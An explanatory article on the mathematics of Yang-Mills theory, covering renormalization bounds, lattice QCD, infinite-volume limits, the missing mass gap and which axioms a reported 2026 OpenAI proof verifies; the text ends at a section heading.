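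The target is easy to hit. In the model

x′ = x − β − b′/x,

a small change in x grows by a factor 1 + b′/x² at each step. With n steps to go, x is proportional to n, so the product of all these factors stays finite, just as the sum of 1/n² does. An error of 0.01 in the starting value of 1/g² thus produces an error of similar size at the end, which for SU(3) amounts to a change of about 7 percent in the unit of length.

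A scalar field's mass term, by contrast, grows by a factor of L² at each step. With L = 2, an error in the initial mass grows by a factor of 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, over a hundred steps, so the starting value must be correct to about 60 decimal places. Gauge symmetry forbids a mass term for the gauge field, which would be a multiple of A². This is a large part of why pure Yang-Mills theory is a more promising candidate than most theories in four dimensions.

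The target value of the final coupling can still be chosen freely. A larger value in a box of fixed size means that 1/Λ is shorter relative to the box, so changing the target amounts to studying the same theory in a box of a different size.

### Bounds that hold at every spacing

Once the coupling is under control, the remaining terms in the action need a bound that does not get worse as the lattice gets finer. Suppose that r measures their size, after one has separated out the classical action and the running coupling. Each step shrinks the old terms and creates new ones, so an estimate might have the form

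r′ ≤ r/2 + Cg².

If r is at most 2Cg² before the step, then it is at most Cg² + Cg² = 2Cg² afterwards. The coupling grows from step to step, so this is at most 2C times the new g². By induction, the bound holds with the same C after any number of steps.

The factor 1/2 is essential because without it r would accumulate the sum of all the g², which grows like ln k and has no limit. The factor shrinks old contributions so that only the last few steps matter, and the theory then depends on its starting point only through the coupling.

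Counting powers of length suggests an even smaller factor. With L = 2, terms with two more derivatives than Tr F² should shrink to a quarter of their size at each step, which leaves room for the constants that appear in a rigorous estimate.

There is still the matter of what "size" means for a function of astronomically many links. The usual answer is to write the function as a sum over connected sets X of blocks,

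R = Σ_X R_X, with |R_X| ≤ r exp(−κ|X|),

where R_X depends only on the links in X, |X| is the number of blocks and κ is a fixed rate. A block in four dimensions has eight neighbours across its faces, and a standard count shows that at most about 22ᵐ connected sets of m blocks contain a given block. Since ln 22 is about 3.1, any κ above 3.1 makes the sum over all of them finite. With κ = 5, the total is about 0.17r. A link therefore feels a small total effect from the rest of the box, whether the box contains a thousand blocks or 10¹⁰⁰.

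The rate κ also has to hold at every step, even though integrating over a fluctuation joins neighbouring sets and weakens the decay a little. Merging blocks into larger ones makes up for this. A straight row of ten blocks fits into at most six blocks of twice the width. The factor exp(−10κ), shared among six blocks, gives a rate of about 1.67κ per block, so large sets gain more decay than they lose. A single small block still occupies one large block and gains nothing, so for small sets the proof must rely on the counting of derivatives. The two kinds of set need separate treatment, which accounts for some of the length of renormalization-group proofs.

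### Observables in the shrinking lattice

The common way to get correlation functions is to add a source to the action. If O is an observable, replace exp(−S) by exp(−S + tO) and call the resulting integral Z(t). Differentiating once with respect to t at t = 0 gives

Z′(0)/Z(0) = ⟨O⟩.

Each observable has its own source tᵢ, and differentiating once with respect to each source gives the observables' correlation function. Because the sources are part of the action, the same renormalization steps apply to them, and one can follow how each observable changes as its links disappear.

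Local fields pose a problem because, in the continuum, the average of Tr F² over a small region has infinite variance. At weak coupling and short distance, the correlation of two field strengths grows like 1/r⁴, where r is now the distance between them, so the correlation of Tr F² at two points grows like 1/r⁸. The mean square of the average is found by integrating this correlation over all pairs of points in the region. In four dimensions the number of pairs at distance r is proportional to r³, and the integral of r³/r⁸ diverges at r = 0. The expansion of exp(tO) would therefore already have an infinite term at order t².

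The remedy is to keep the points apart and use only the terms linear in each source. This is enough for the Osterwalder-Schrader axioms, because the reconstruction theorem builds the quantum theory from correlation functions at distinct points. Points a distance d apart lie in separate blocks until the blocks are about d wide. Until then, each source evolves almost independently, and the estimates for one source apply to all of them. The sources affect each other strongly only in the remaining steps, whose number depends on d but not on the lattice spacing.

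Tr F² has an advantage over other local fields because it is the term that 1/g² multiplies in the action. If 1/g² is allowed to vary slightly from place to place, changing it near a point y inserts the action density at y into every average. In the previous model, a small change in the starting value of 1/g² led to a change of similar size at the end. So, when the field is normalised so that a link matrix is exp(aA), Tr F² needs no factor that grows with the number of steps. Other polynomials in F generally do need one, and a proof that covers every polynomial has to determine the right power for each.

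The observable O = 1 − (1/3)Re Tr U_p needs a subtraction. On a fine SU(3) lattice, its average is about g²/3, nearly all of it from fluctuations a few lattice steps long. The contribution from fluctuations at a fixed physical distance falls by a factor of 16 each time the spacing is halved, so after 20 halvings it is about 10²⁴ times smaller. Nobody could compute the short-distance contribution accurately enough to subtract it by hand, but replacing O with O − ⟨O⟩ removes it exactly at every spacing.

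A proof could instead track Wilson loops, but it would still have to recover the local fields that the Clay problem requires from those loops.

### Extracting the limit

If all these bounds hold, there are two standard ways to get a continuum theory from them, and one gives a stronger conclusion than the other.

The weaker method uses compactness. Suppose the observables of interest are listed as O₁, O₂, O₃ and so on. The averages of O₁ at all the spacings form a bounded sequence, so they converge along some subsequence of spacings. That subsequence has a further subsequence along which the averages of O₂ also converge, and so on down the list. The diagonal sequence consists of the first spacing in the first subsequence, the second spacing in the second, and so on. Every average on the list converges along this sequence. The list only needs to include observables arbitrarily close to any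 other, provided that the averages vary continuously with the observable.

A limit of this kind can still meet Jaffe and Witten's condition that the proof establish the limit's properties. Reflection positivity carries over from the lattice, and rotation symmetry can follow as the terms that favour the lattice axes shrink. But a different choice of lattice spacings might give a different theory.

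The stronger method compares neighbouring spacings: a lattice with k steps remaining and a finer one with k + 1. After one step, the finer lattice has the same spacing as the first, and the two theories differ only in their actions. Adding a step is therefore the same as changing the starting action, which the earlier model already covered. If the first step creates a remainder of size ε and the bare coupling is adjusted to keep the final coupling fixed, the final theories differ by about ε/2ᵏ. The differences from this point on add up to at most 2ε/2ᵏ, so the whole sequence converges to a single limit.

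Adding up corrections of order g⁴ converges slowly, because each refinement changes the result by about 1/k². These changes affect the coupling and the normalisation of the observables, and fixing both at the end of the calculation absorbs them. The remainder shrinks much faster, as a power of the lattice spacing a. In Yang-Mills theory itself, the coupling also affects the remainder, but this slows the convergence only slightly as long as g is small. Simulations of the pure theory show the same pattern, with errors that fall roughly as a².

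The comparison requires two actions to get closer to each other, but the previous stage's upper limit on r only shows that both are close to a standard form. The proof must therefore also estimate how the output of a step changes when its input changes, for every term in the action and every source. This adds substantially to a result like Balaban's, which bounds the action at each spacing separately.

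### Quantum chromodynamics

OpenAI also announced the existence of QCD, in which quarks interact through the SU(3) gauge field. Quarks bring new variables with unusual rules. No two of them can occupy the same state, and the path integral expresses this with quantities that change sign when one exchanges them,

η₁η₂ = −η₂η₁,

so the square of each is zero. Integrating over them for a fixed gauge field multiplies the weight by a determinant:

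exp(−S(U)) det(D(U) + m).

Here m is the quark's mass, and D(U) describes how a quark moves through the gauge field. Each type of quark contributes one such factor.

The determinant involves every link at once, so the weight is no longer a product of local factors. In Wilson's version of lattice quarks, the determinant for a single type of quark is real but can be negative, and then the weight is not a probability. Two types with the same mass give the square of a real number, which is never negative, but the six quarks in nature have different masses, so arguments that rely on probabilities need a replacement.

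The changing signs also help, because they make most of the products in a determinant cancel. The determinant of a ten-by-ten matrix is a sum of 10! = 3,628,800 products. If no entry exceeds 1 in size, that number bounds the determinant, but Hadamard's inequality lowers the bound to 10⁵ = 100,000. For an n-by-n matrix the bound is n^(n/2) instead of n!, which is why expansions in quark variables often converge where similar expansions for ordinary fields do not. A proof can keep the quark variables through the renormalization steps and use such bounds at each one.

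Putting quarks on a lattice also creates unwanted copies of them. The natural replacement for a derivative is the difference between the values on either side of a site, divided by 2a. For a wave with momentum p, this gives sin(pa)/a in place of p. It is correctly zero at p = 0, but it is also zero at p = π/a. With two zeros in each of four directions, one quark on the lattice becomes 16 particles in the continuum.

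This matters because quarks weaken asymptotic freedom. They screen the charge as electrons do in electromagnetism, and for SU(3) the constant becomes

b₀ = (33 − 2n)/(48π²),

where n is the number of quark types. With the six known types the numerator is 21, and the theory is asymptotically free for n up to 16. One uncorrected lattice quark would reduce it to 1. Two would make it negative, and the coupling would then grow towards short distances.

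Wilson's remedy gives the 15 unwanted particles a mass of order 1/a, so they disappear in the continuum limit. It also shifts the mass of the wanted quark by about g²/a, which one has to cancel by adjusting the bare mass. Unlike the bare coupling, the bare mass needs fine tuning, because an error in it doubles each time the spacing is halved. More elaborate lattice quarks avoid the shift but have a more complicated D(U).

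Quarks change the physics at long distances too. Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, compares the field between a quark and an antiquark to a stretched string, which stores more energy as they separate. Eventually the string has enough energy to create another quark and antiquark, and it breaks, leaving two bound systems. The pure theory has no quarks, so the string cannot break in this way. Because it can break in QCD, a large Wilson loop is a less direct test of confinement there. QCD also has observables that the pure theory lacks, such as a quark and an antiquark joined by a product of link matrices.

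### Completions of the Standard Model

The most ambitious claim concerns a grand unified theory, in which a single simple group contains the Standard Model's gauge groups. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), OpenAI's theory describes the Standard Model at very small scales.

The Standard Model is a poor candidate for a continuum limit because the U(1) part of its gauge group, SU(3) × SU(2) × U(1), is not asymptotically free. The U(1) coupling grows as distances shrink, and in the one-loop formula it becomes infinite at roughly 10⁻⁵⁷ metres. The formula already fails at larger distances, and 10⁻⁵⁷ metres is far too short to affect any experiment, but a continuum theory has to make sense at every distance.

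The Higgs field has a similar problem, because its interaction with itself also tends to grow at short distances. For a simpler, one-component scalar field, Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved in 2021 that the continuum limit in four dimensions has no interaction. If one refines the lattice while holding the bare coupling fixed, the interaction at any physical distance goes to zero. This gives a reason to look for a different theory at short distances, though it does not prove that the Standard Model fails in the same way, since its Higgs field also interacts with gauge fields and quarks.

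A completion should behave like the Standard Model at the distances experiments can reach and remain well defined at shorter ones. Unification removes the U(1) problem because U(1) becomes part of a larger non-commuting group. In the simplest example, SU(5), the gauge field contributes 11 × 5 = 55 to the numerator of b₀. Three families of quarks and leptons subtract 12, and the scalar fields of the simplest model subtract 3, leaving 40. This is well above zero, so the gauge coupling is asymptotically free.

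The scalar fields need more care. Let λ be the strength of their self-interaction, and let s = ln(1/r) increase towards short distances. Typical one-loop equations have the form

dg²/ds = −βg⁴ and dλ/ds = Pλ² − Qλg² + Rg⁴,

with positive constants β, P, Q and R. Dividing λ by g² gives a ratio ρ that obeys

dρ/ds = g²(Pρ² − (Q − β)ρ + R).

If ρ settles at a fixed positive value, λ goes to zero together with g². ρ can settle this way only if Q > β and (Q − β)² ≥ 4PR. For example, when P = 1, Q = 6, R = 4 and β = 1, the bracket is (ρ − 1)(ρ − 4), so any ρ that starts below 4 approaches 1 at short distances. If β is 3 instead, the bracket is always positive, and ρ grows until λ becomes infinite.

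If the gauge coupling falls too quickly at short distances, the scalar couplings don't fall to zero with it. Extra matter slows its fall, but too much matter destroys asymptotic freedom. Model builders therefore have to choose the particles so that every coupling goes to zero at short distances, including those between the scalars and the quarks. This limits the choice of theory before any estimates begin. Scalars also bring back the mass parameters that need extreme fine tuning.

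The weak force is also hard to put on a lattice, because it acts only on left-handed particles. The 16 particles that come from one lattice quark include equal numbers of left-handed and right-handed ones. Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya showed in 1981 that this pairing is unavoidable under broad assumptions about the lattice theory. Wilson's mass term does not help here, because it joins left-handed and right-handed particles that the gauge symmetry treats differently. The determinant also becomes complex. A lattice construction must either relax one of Nielsen and Ninomiya's assumptions or add partner particles and explain why they are absent at the distances we observe.

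A proof that a completion exists would be valuable because it would show that at least one theory can contain the Standard Model's physics and still make sense at every distance. It would not show that the theory describes nature. Experiments have ruled out the simplest SU(5) theory, in which protons decay too quickly, but those results don't affect whether the theory is mathematically consistent.

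The committee's positive assessment covers only the pure theory. Douglas and colleagues released the unassessed material on 25 November, along with its known problems. They wrote that the release was "not an endorsement" and promised their own assessments as soon as those are ready.

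## Infinite volume and the missing mass gap

The Clay problem requires a theory on all of four-dimensional spacetime, so the lattice spacing must shrink to zero and the box must also grow to infinity. A finer lattice adds short-wavelength variables, which interact weakly, but a larger box adds long-wavelength ones, which interact strongly.

### Where the expansions stop working

For SU(3) in a box whose final lattice has g² = 1, the one-loop formula lowers 1/g² by about 0.097 with each further doubling of the lattice spacing. After about ten doublings, 1/g² reaches zero and the coupling becomes infinite. This infinity is an artifact of the formula, which fails earlier, when the terms it leaves out become as large as the ones it keeps. Extending the box to all of spacetime requires infinitely many doublings.

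The treatment of large fields breaks down even sooner. In the estimate for SU(2), a large field on a plaquette has weight exp(−2 ln²(1/g²)), which is negligible at g² = 0.01 but 0.38 at g² = 0.5 and 1 at g² = 1. Up to about 22ᵐ connected regions of m blocks contain a given block, so the sum over regions is sure to converge only if each block contributes less than 1/22, which roughly requires g² < 0.29. Better estimates would raise this threshold, but the method cannot work at couplings where large fields are typical, because it relies on them being rare.

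If the theory has a mass gap m, averages in successively larger boxes converge very quickly. Correlations then fall with distance r like exp(−mr), so a change at the edge of a box of side ℓ affects the middle by about exp(−mℓ/2). For mℓ = 20 this factor is 5 × 10⁻⁵, and doubling ℓ squares it. This argument requires the mass gap because it relies on exponential decay.

Jaffe and Witten also suggested that a uniform gap in finite boxes may play a fundamental role in proving that the infinite-volume limit exists. They were much less hopeful about this part of the problem than about the torus, and wrote that no ideas then available pointed towards a uniform gap.

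### Two limits of one model

Without a gap one can fall back on compactness, which gives a limit along some subsequence of boxes. The Ising model of magnets shows how such limits can differ. Each site of a two-dimensional grid has a spin σ equal to 1 or −1, and a configuration has probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where T is the temperature and

E = −Σ σ_xσ_y,

summed over neighbouring pairs. Set all the spins along the edge of a square box to 1 and let the box grow. At high temperature the average spin at the centre goes to zero. Below the critical temperature of about 2.27 it tends instead to

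M = (1 − sinh(2/T)⁻⁴)^(1/8),

a formula whose derivation Yang published in 1952, two years before his paper with Mills. At T = 2 this is 0.91. If the edge spins are all −1, the average tends to −0.91.

The edge still affects the centre at any distance, by an argument due to Rudolf Peierls. If the edge is 1 and the centre is −1, a closed wall must separate them. A wall of length n adds energy 2n, so it occurs with probability at most exp(−2n/T), and fewer than n·3ⁿ walls of that length surround the centre. At T = 1, the probability that any wall surrounds the centre is therefore at most the sum of n·3ⁿ·exp(−2n) over n = 4, 6, 8, …, which is about 0.14. The centre agrees with the edge at least 85 percent of the time, however large the box.

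Now suppose the edge is set to 1 for boxes of side 10, 30, 50 and so on, and to −1 for boxes of side 20, 40, 60 and so on. The average at the centre eventually alternates between 0.91 and −0.91, so the full sequence has no limit. The boxes with edge 1 and those with edge −1 each have a limit, and both limits are valid infinite magnets.

These two magnets are mirror images and have the same energies. Limits can differ in more important ways. For example, water at its boiling point can fill an infinite volume as a liquid or as steam. If something similar happened in Yang-Mills theory, two sequences of boxes with the same action could give different ratios of particle masses.

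### Symmetry, clustering and the vacuum

A box with opposite faces joined has no edge to favour either sign. In the Ising model below the critical temperature, its limit is an equal mixture of the two magnets. The average spin is then zero, but two distant spins still agree more often than not, because both belong to the same magnet:

⟨σ_xσ_y⟩ → M² ≈ 0.83 at T = 2.

Clustering would require zero, the product of the separate averages.

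The failure also shows up in the Hilbert space. We take one direction of the grid as imaginary time and let B be the average spin over a very large region at positive times. B is 0.91 in one magnet and −0.91 in the other. The state BΩ is a second vacuum, because it has length 0.91, does not change under translations, and has inner product ⟨B⟩ = 0 with Ω.

Splitting the mixture into its two magnets repairs this, because each magnet clusters and has a single vacuum. General theorems provide such a split for scalar fields. So a theory can have a unique vacuum even though the infinite-volume limit that produced it is not unique. The Clay problem requires a unique vacuum, but not that every sequence of boxes lead to the same theory.

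Rotation symmetry is harder to prove than translation symmetry because a box has preferred directions. A box with joined faces looks the same from every point, so translation symmetry survives in any limit of such boxes. If upright boxes lead to some limit, boxes tilted by 10 degrees lead to the same limit tilted by 10 degrees. If all large boxes give the same theory, the tilted and untilted limits are equal, and the theory is symmetric under rotation. Without uniqueness, the symmetry needs another proof.

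Some infinite-volume limits have a preferred direction. In the three-dimensional Ising model at low temperature, one can fix the spins on the edge of the box at 1 on the upper half and −1 on the lower half. This produces two regions, and Roland Dobrushin showed in 1972 that the surface between them stays in place as the box grows. The infinite magnet therefore has mostly 1s above the surface and mostly −1s below it.

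If a limit is not rotationally symmetric, averaging it over all rotations would make it symmetric, but the average might not be reflection positive. Each rotated theory is reflection positive across a rotated hyperplane, and not necessarily across the original one. The average would also be a mixture of the rotated theories, so it could fail to cluster.

### The infinite-volume limit in the 2026 proof

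As Antipov reported, OpenAI's work does not establish that the infinite-volume limit is unique, so a different sequence of boxes could give a different theory with the same gauge group and the same scale Λ. Physicists expect only one theory for the ordinary Yang-Mills action, but the evidence for this is the same as the evidence for the mass gap.

Antipov does not explain how the proof reaches infinite volume or whether the resulting theory clusters, and the 25 November statement by Douglas and colleagues does not discuss either point. A mass gap would imply clustering, but the proof does not establish one, so clustering would need a separate argument, perhaps one that splits the theory into parts with one vacuum each.

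The existence result would hold even if the limit were not unique, because one theory with the required properties is enough. But predictions made from the construction might then depend on the choice of limit. For example, the glueball mass might differ between limits, in which case the action alone would not determine it.

### Energies and exponential decay

The mass m is the largest Δ for which the Hamiltonian H has no spectrum between 0 and Δ. Jaffe and Witten require m to be finite, which rules out a theory that contains only its vacuum.

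To connect this with correlations, let A be an observable at positive times whose average is zero, and correlate it with a copy moved forward by a time s:

C(s) = (A, exp(−sH)A) = Σₖ wₖ exp(−sEₖ).

Here wₖ is the squared length of the part of the state that has energy Eₖ, so it is never negative. (For a continuous range of energies the sum becomes an integral.) If the vacuum is unique, the zero average means that it does not contribute. When every other energy is at least Δ, each exponential is at most exp(−sΔ), and therefore

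C(s) ≤ C(0) exp(−sΔ).

The converse also holds. If A has some weight w on energies up to E, where E is less than Δ, then C(s) is at least w·exp(−sE), which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of exp(−sΔ). So if correlations decay at least as fast as exp(−sΔ) for enough observables to approximate every state, there are no energies between 0 and Δ. The constant multiplying exp(−sΔ) may depend on the observable, but the rate Δ must be the same for all.

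In electromagnetism photons can have arbitrarily little energy, and for the field strength the sum becomes

∫ E³ exp(−sE) dE = 6/s⁴,

up to a constant. Doubling the distance always divides this correlation by 16, whereas a correlation that decays exponentially eventually drops by far more.

The same decay holds in space by Euclidean symmetry. Jaffe and Witten give the bound exp(−C|x − y|) for any C < Δ once the points are far enough apart. They add that this may help extend results from flat spacetime to curved four-dimensional spaces.

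A gap in a finite box does not imply a gap in infinite volume. Photons in a box of side ℓ have a gap of 2π/ℓ, the energy of the longest light wave that fits, and this gap disappears as the box grows. A gap above one vacuum also does not rule out other vacua. In either Ising magnet at T = 2, correlations between the spins' fluctuations around their average decay exponentially with distance, yet the other magnet exists too. In a finite box, the two magnets produce a pair of lowest energies whose difference shrinks exponentially with the width of the box. Jaffe and Witten's uniform gap is a strong condition because it excludes both the photon and the pair of magnets.

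### The proof at strong coupling

On the lattice, mathematicians can prove a mass gap if the coupling is strong enough. Osterwalder and Seiler did so in 1978 with an expansion in powers of 1/g². Douglas and Rajasekaran's library *lgt* contains a different proof, written in Lean and completed in May 2026. It follows lecture notes by Chatterjee and uses a condition that Dobrushin introduced in 1968.

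Wilson's action multiplies the sum over plaquettes by β = 2/g². At β = 0, every link matrix is random and independent of the rest. For small β, each link depends slightly on the links it shares a plaquette with. Dobrushin's condition is that these influences, summed over all the other links, total at most some α < 1. A disturbance then keeps at most a fraction α of its strength after one step between links, α² after two, and so on.

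The theorem covers the group U(n) on a periodic lattice in d ≥ 2 dimensions with at least three sites a side. It requires

β < 1/(32n(d − 1)).

For two plaquettes p and q that are D lattice steps apart, the average of Re Tr U_p · Re Tr U_q then differs from the product of the separate averages by at most

(32n²/(1 − α)) α^((D−1)/2),

with the exponent rounded down to a whole number. The factor 1/2 is there because two links of the same plaquette can be up to two steps apart, so a disturbance may cover the distance in half as many stages. For α = 1/2 the decay rate is ½ ln 2, or about 0.35 per lattice step.

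The bound does not depend on the size of the box, so it still holds as the box grows. Dobrushin's condition also guarantees that the infinite-volume limit is unique, whatever the boundary conditions. At strong coupling, this resolves both difficulties in this part of the Clay problem.

### From strong coupling to the continuum

For n = 3 in four dimensions, the condition is β < 1/288, which means g² > 576. Simulations of SU(3) use values of g² near 1, and g² goes to zero in the continuum limit. A sharper proof would lower the threshold on g² considerably, but any fixed positive threshold would still exclude the continuum limit.

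The decay rate shows the same problem in physical units. A rate of 0.35 per lattice step is a mass of 0.35/a, which goes to infinity in the continuum limit. A particle of finite mass m needs a rate of ma per step, and by the one-loop formula this is

ma = (m/Λ) exp(−1/(2b₀g²)).

For SU(3) the exponential is about 8 × 10⁻⁴ at g² = 1 and 7 × 10⁻³² at g² = 0.1. It vanishes faster than any power of g as g goes to zero, so its expansion in powers of g is zero at every order. The gap therefore does not appear in the weak-coupling expansion, however many terms one calculates.

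The gap also cannot simply be extrapolated from strong to weak coupling, as the U(1) lattice theory shows. The theorem in *lgt* includes n = 1, so in four dimensions the U(1) plaquette correlations decay exponentially for β < 1/96, but at weak coupling the theory has a massless photon.

A natural plan is to start at weak coupling and apply renormalization steps until the effective coupling is strong enough for a method like Dobrushin's. The library has a version of this for simpler, nearest-neighbour spin models. If one can certify that coarse-graining contracts the interaction by a factor below 1, exponential decay on the original lattice follows. Several inputs to this version are still hypotheses. For Yang-Mills theory, the plan requires carrying the whole action, including its remainder, through a range of couplings where large fields are common but neighbouring links still influence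 each other strongly, and nobody has done this.

### The evidence for a gap

Some of the evidence comes from experiment. The nuclear force has a short range, and the theory of it, QCD, agrees with many measurements. Antipov points out that quark masses account for very little of the mass of ordinary matter. Most of it comes from motion and interaction energy, in which gluons play a leading part although they have no rest mass. So a theory with massless ingredients can evidently produce heavy particles. But nature includes quarks, and its lightest strongly interacting particle, the pion, is made of a quark and an antiquark, so experiments test the pure theory only indirectly.

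Simulations test the mass gap directly, and for pure SU(3) they put the lightest glueball at about 1.7 GeV, almost twice the mass of a proton. Physicists extract this number from the rate at which C(s) falls. Because all the weights in the formula for C(s) are non-negative, the measured rate can never be lower than the lowest energy that the observable creates, and it approaches that energy from above as s increases. A simulation thus gives an upper bound on the mass of the lightest state, while a gap is a lower bound on that mass.

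Suppose, for instance, that a thousandth of an observable's weight belongs to a state of energy 1 and the rest to a state of energy 3:

C(s) = 0.001 exp(−s) + 0.999 exp(−3s).

The decay rate of C(s) is 2.95 between s = 1 and s = 2, so a measurement that stopped there would give a mass near 3. Between s = 6 and s = 7 the rate is only 1.01. But by s = 6, C(s) has fallen to about 2.5 millionths of its starting value, while the statistical noise in a glueball measurement does not fall with it. Detecting the signal there would therefore take more than 100 billion independent configurations.

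Physicists reduce this problem by combining many observables to pick out the lightest state, and different combinations agree. It would be very surprising if they had all missed a much lighter glueball. But no finite list of observables can rule out a state that has almost no overlap with any of them, and the simulations have the same limits on spacing and box size as all lattice results.

Theoretical support for the mass gap is limited. Jaffe and Witten wrote that one can see the gap to some extent in highly simplified models, such as lattice gauge theory at strong coupling. For QCD itself, they knew of no convincing calculation of the gap, even one that was "not mathematically complete". The continuum limit had more support, because asymptotic freedom gave physicists a detailed reason to expect it and Balaban's work provided a method for proving it.

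A proof of the gap would also not settle confinement or the existence of an "upper gap" between the energy of a single particle at rest and the continuous range of energies above it. Jaffe and Witten list these as separate extensions of the problem.

Antipov reported on 1 December 2026 that the mass gap was still unproved. The Clay Mathematics Institute's statement of 4 December discussed the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier-Stokes problem but did not mention Yang-Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues have received several submissions on the four-dimensional theory from outside OpenAI, but have not said whether any concerns the gap.

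## Which axioms the theorem verifies, and whether the theory is Yang-Mills

The existence half of the Clay problem requires a proof that, for every compact simple group G, there is a quantum field theory that satisfies the axioms and is the Yang-Mills theory of G. Lean can check a proof of a formal version of this statement, but people have to judge whether the formal version means the same thing. This is fairly easy for the axioms, because mathematicians settled their wording in the 1970s. But nobody had settled how to state "is the Yang-Mills theory of G" formally, and OpenAI's first formal theorem was weak on this point.

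### The axioms one by one

Antipov reports that the committee considers the first half of the Clay problem solved. That half includes the axioms, so the verdict implies that they hold, but an outsider cannot tell from the verdict alone in which form they hold, or for which observables. Douglas and colleagues did not go through the theorem's clauses in their statements of 3 and 25 November. In the table below, "implied" means that a property follows from the overall verdict, and "unclear" means that neither those two statements nor Antipov's reports settle the matter.

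| Requirement | Does the theorem establish it? | Observables and form |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | Implied | Unclear. Reconstruction needs more than the 1973 bound, such as the linear growth condition or the Glimm-Jaffe bound. |
| Euclidean covariance | Implied | Unclear for which observables. It must hold for all rotations, including those that the lattice breaks. |
| Reflection positivity | Implied | Unclear whether for local fields, Wilson loops or both. |
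| Symmetry under permutations | Implied | Automatic if the correlation functions are averages over a probability measure. |
| Clustering, or a unique vacuum | Unclear | The Clay problem requires a unique vacuum, but without a mass gap this needs a separate argument. |
| Wightman axioms in real time | Implied | Unclear whether the formal theorem includes the reconstruction or stops at the Euclidean axioms. |
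| A local field for each gauge-invariant polynomial in the curvature | Unclear | Tr F² alone would not be enough. |
| Agreement with asymptotic freedom at short distances | Unclear | The committee tested whether the theory is Yang-Mills theory, but its statement of 25 November does not describe the tests. |
| Unique infinite-volume limit | No | |
| Mass gap | No | |

The choice of observables determines how much of the theory the axioms describe. In the SU(3) theory, for example, charge conjugation, which swaps each colour charge with its opposite, leaves Tr F² unchanged. It also leaves products of Tr F² at different points unchanged, so they cannot create a state that changes sign under charge conjugation. Physicists expect the theory to have glueballs that do change sign. A theorem that covered only Tr F² would leave these glueballs out of the reconstructed Hilbert space, even though every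 axiom would hold. This is one reason to ask for a field for every polynomial.

### Free fields that pass

The Osterwalder-Schrader axioms don't refer to a group, a gauge field or an action. A theorem stating only that some theory satisfies them "for every compact simple group G" could therefore be proved by ignoring G and using the free scalar field every time. Months before OpenAI's model began work, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues had already verified in Lean that the free scalar field satisfies the axioms, which would have been enough to prove such a theorem.

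Jaffe and Witten exclude this example by asking for a non-trivial theory. Non-trivial can't just mean that the correlation functions are not Gaussian, because a theory without interactions can meet that condition. Gaussian fields don't interact, but gauge-invariant observables are products of fields, and a product of Gaussian quantities is not Gaussian. For example, if q is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, then O = q² − 1 has ⟨O²⟩ = 2 and ⟨O⁴⟩ = 60, whereas a Gaussian quantity with the same variance would have a fourth moment of 3 × 2² = 12.

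The same happens with free photons. Suppose we have eight independent copies of Maxwell's theory, one for each gluon of SU(3), and replace Tr F² with the sum of the squares of their field strengths. Although the copies do not interact, this sum has a four-point function that does not reduce to two-point functions, and it satisfies the axioms. This example is hard to exclude because the SU(3) theory behaves more and more like eight free photons at shorter distances. A mass gap would rule it out, since photons are massless, but the 2026 proof does not establish one.

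A Gaussian field can even have exactly the same two-point function as a scalar observable in Yang-Mills theory. In any theory that satisfies the axioms, the two-point function of a scalar observable is a sum of free two-point functions with various masses and positive weights, or an integral where the masses form a continuous range. A Gaussian field with this two-point function, called a generalised free field, also satisfies the axioms. If it had the two-point function of Tr F², it would give the right mass for the lightest glueball that Tr F² creates, but its particles would never scatter.

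### Lattice limits that lose the interaction

One could instead identify the theory by requiring its correlation functions to be limits of averages in lattice Yang-Mills theory. This rules out using the free scalar field for every group, but it still allows two bad choices of the bare coupling g(a).

If g(a) stays fixed at a large value, correlations vanish at every positive distance. Every observable becomes a constant and the Hilbert space contains only the vacuum, so the axioms hold trivially.

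If g(a) goes to zero too quickly, the limit should be free. Let 1/g²(a) grow at twice the rate that asymptotic freedom requires, so that 1/g²(a) = 4b₀ ln(1/(aΛ)). By the one-loop formula, the coupling at a physical distance r is then

1/g²(r) = 2b₀ ln(1/(aΛ)) + 2b₀ ln(1/(rΛ)).

The first term goes to infinity as the spacing a shrinks, so g(r) goes to zero at every distance. After rescaling the field, one expects free photons.

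In Yang-Mills theory a better choice of g(a) avoids both outcomes. The scalar φ⁴ model in four dimensions has no such choice. Each site x of its lattice carries a real number φ_x, and the action is

S = ½ Σ (φ_x − φ_y)² + Σ (½μφ_x² + (λ/24)φ_x⁴),

where the first sum runs over neighbouring pairs and the second over sites. The term with λ > 0 makes the field interact. To take a continuum limit, one tunes μ so that the correlation length does not shrink with the lattice. Aizenman and Duminil-Copin proved in 2021 that every such limit is Gaussian, whatever value of λ one uses at each spacing.

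Their proof measures the interaction by

U₄ = ⟨φ₁φ₂φ₃φ₄⟩ − ⟨φ₁φ₂⟩⟨φ₃φ₄⟩ − ⟨φ₁φ₃⟩⟨φ₂φ₄⟩ − ⟨φ₁φ₄⟩⟨φ₂φ₃⟩,

which is zero for a Gaussian field. In models of this type, the whole limit is Gaussian if U₄ becomes negligible compared with the products subtracted in it. Aizenman and Duminil-Copin build each φ_x from many spins of the Ising model, where one can write correlations in terms of random paths that join the points. The size of U₄ then depends on how likely a path from point 1 to point 2 is to meet a path from point 3 to point 4.

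Ordinary random walks give a rough estimate of how often two paths meet. If the points are about R lattice steps apart, each path visits about R² of the R⁴ sites in the region, so two paths share about R² × R²/R⁴ = 1 site on average. But paths that meet once tend to meet again nearby, and the average number of meetings, given at least one, grows like ln R. For the overall average to stay near 1, the probability that two paths meet at all must fall like 1/ln R. Two points at a fixed physical distance r are r/a steps apart, so this probability goes to zero in the continuum limit. The paths in the real model are not independent random walks, and most of the work went into proving that some positive power of 1/ln R still bounds the interaction.

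The one-loop formula leads to the same conclusion:

1/λ(r) = 1/λ + (3/16π²) ln(r/a).

However large the bare λ is, λ(r) stays below 53/ln(r/a). The bound is about 2.3 when r is ten billion times the lattice spacing a, and 0.23 when the ratio is 10¹⁰⁰. In Yang-Mills theory the logarithm has the opposite sign, so the limit can't become free in this way. Still, every φ⁴ lattice theory in the sequence is interacting and reflection positive, and one can't tell from the axioms that the interaction has disappeared in the limit. A proof for Yang-Mills theory therefore has to show separately that the interaction survives.

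### What Jaffe and Witten ask for beyond the axioms

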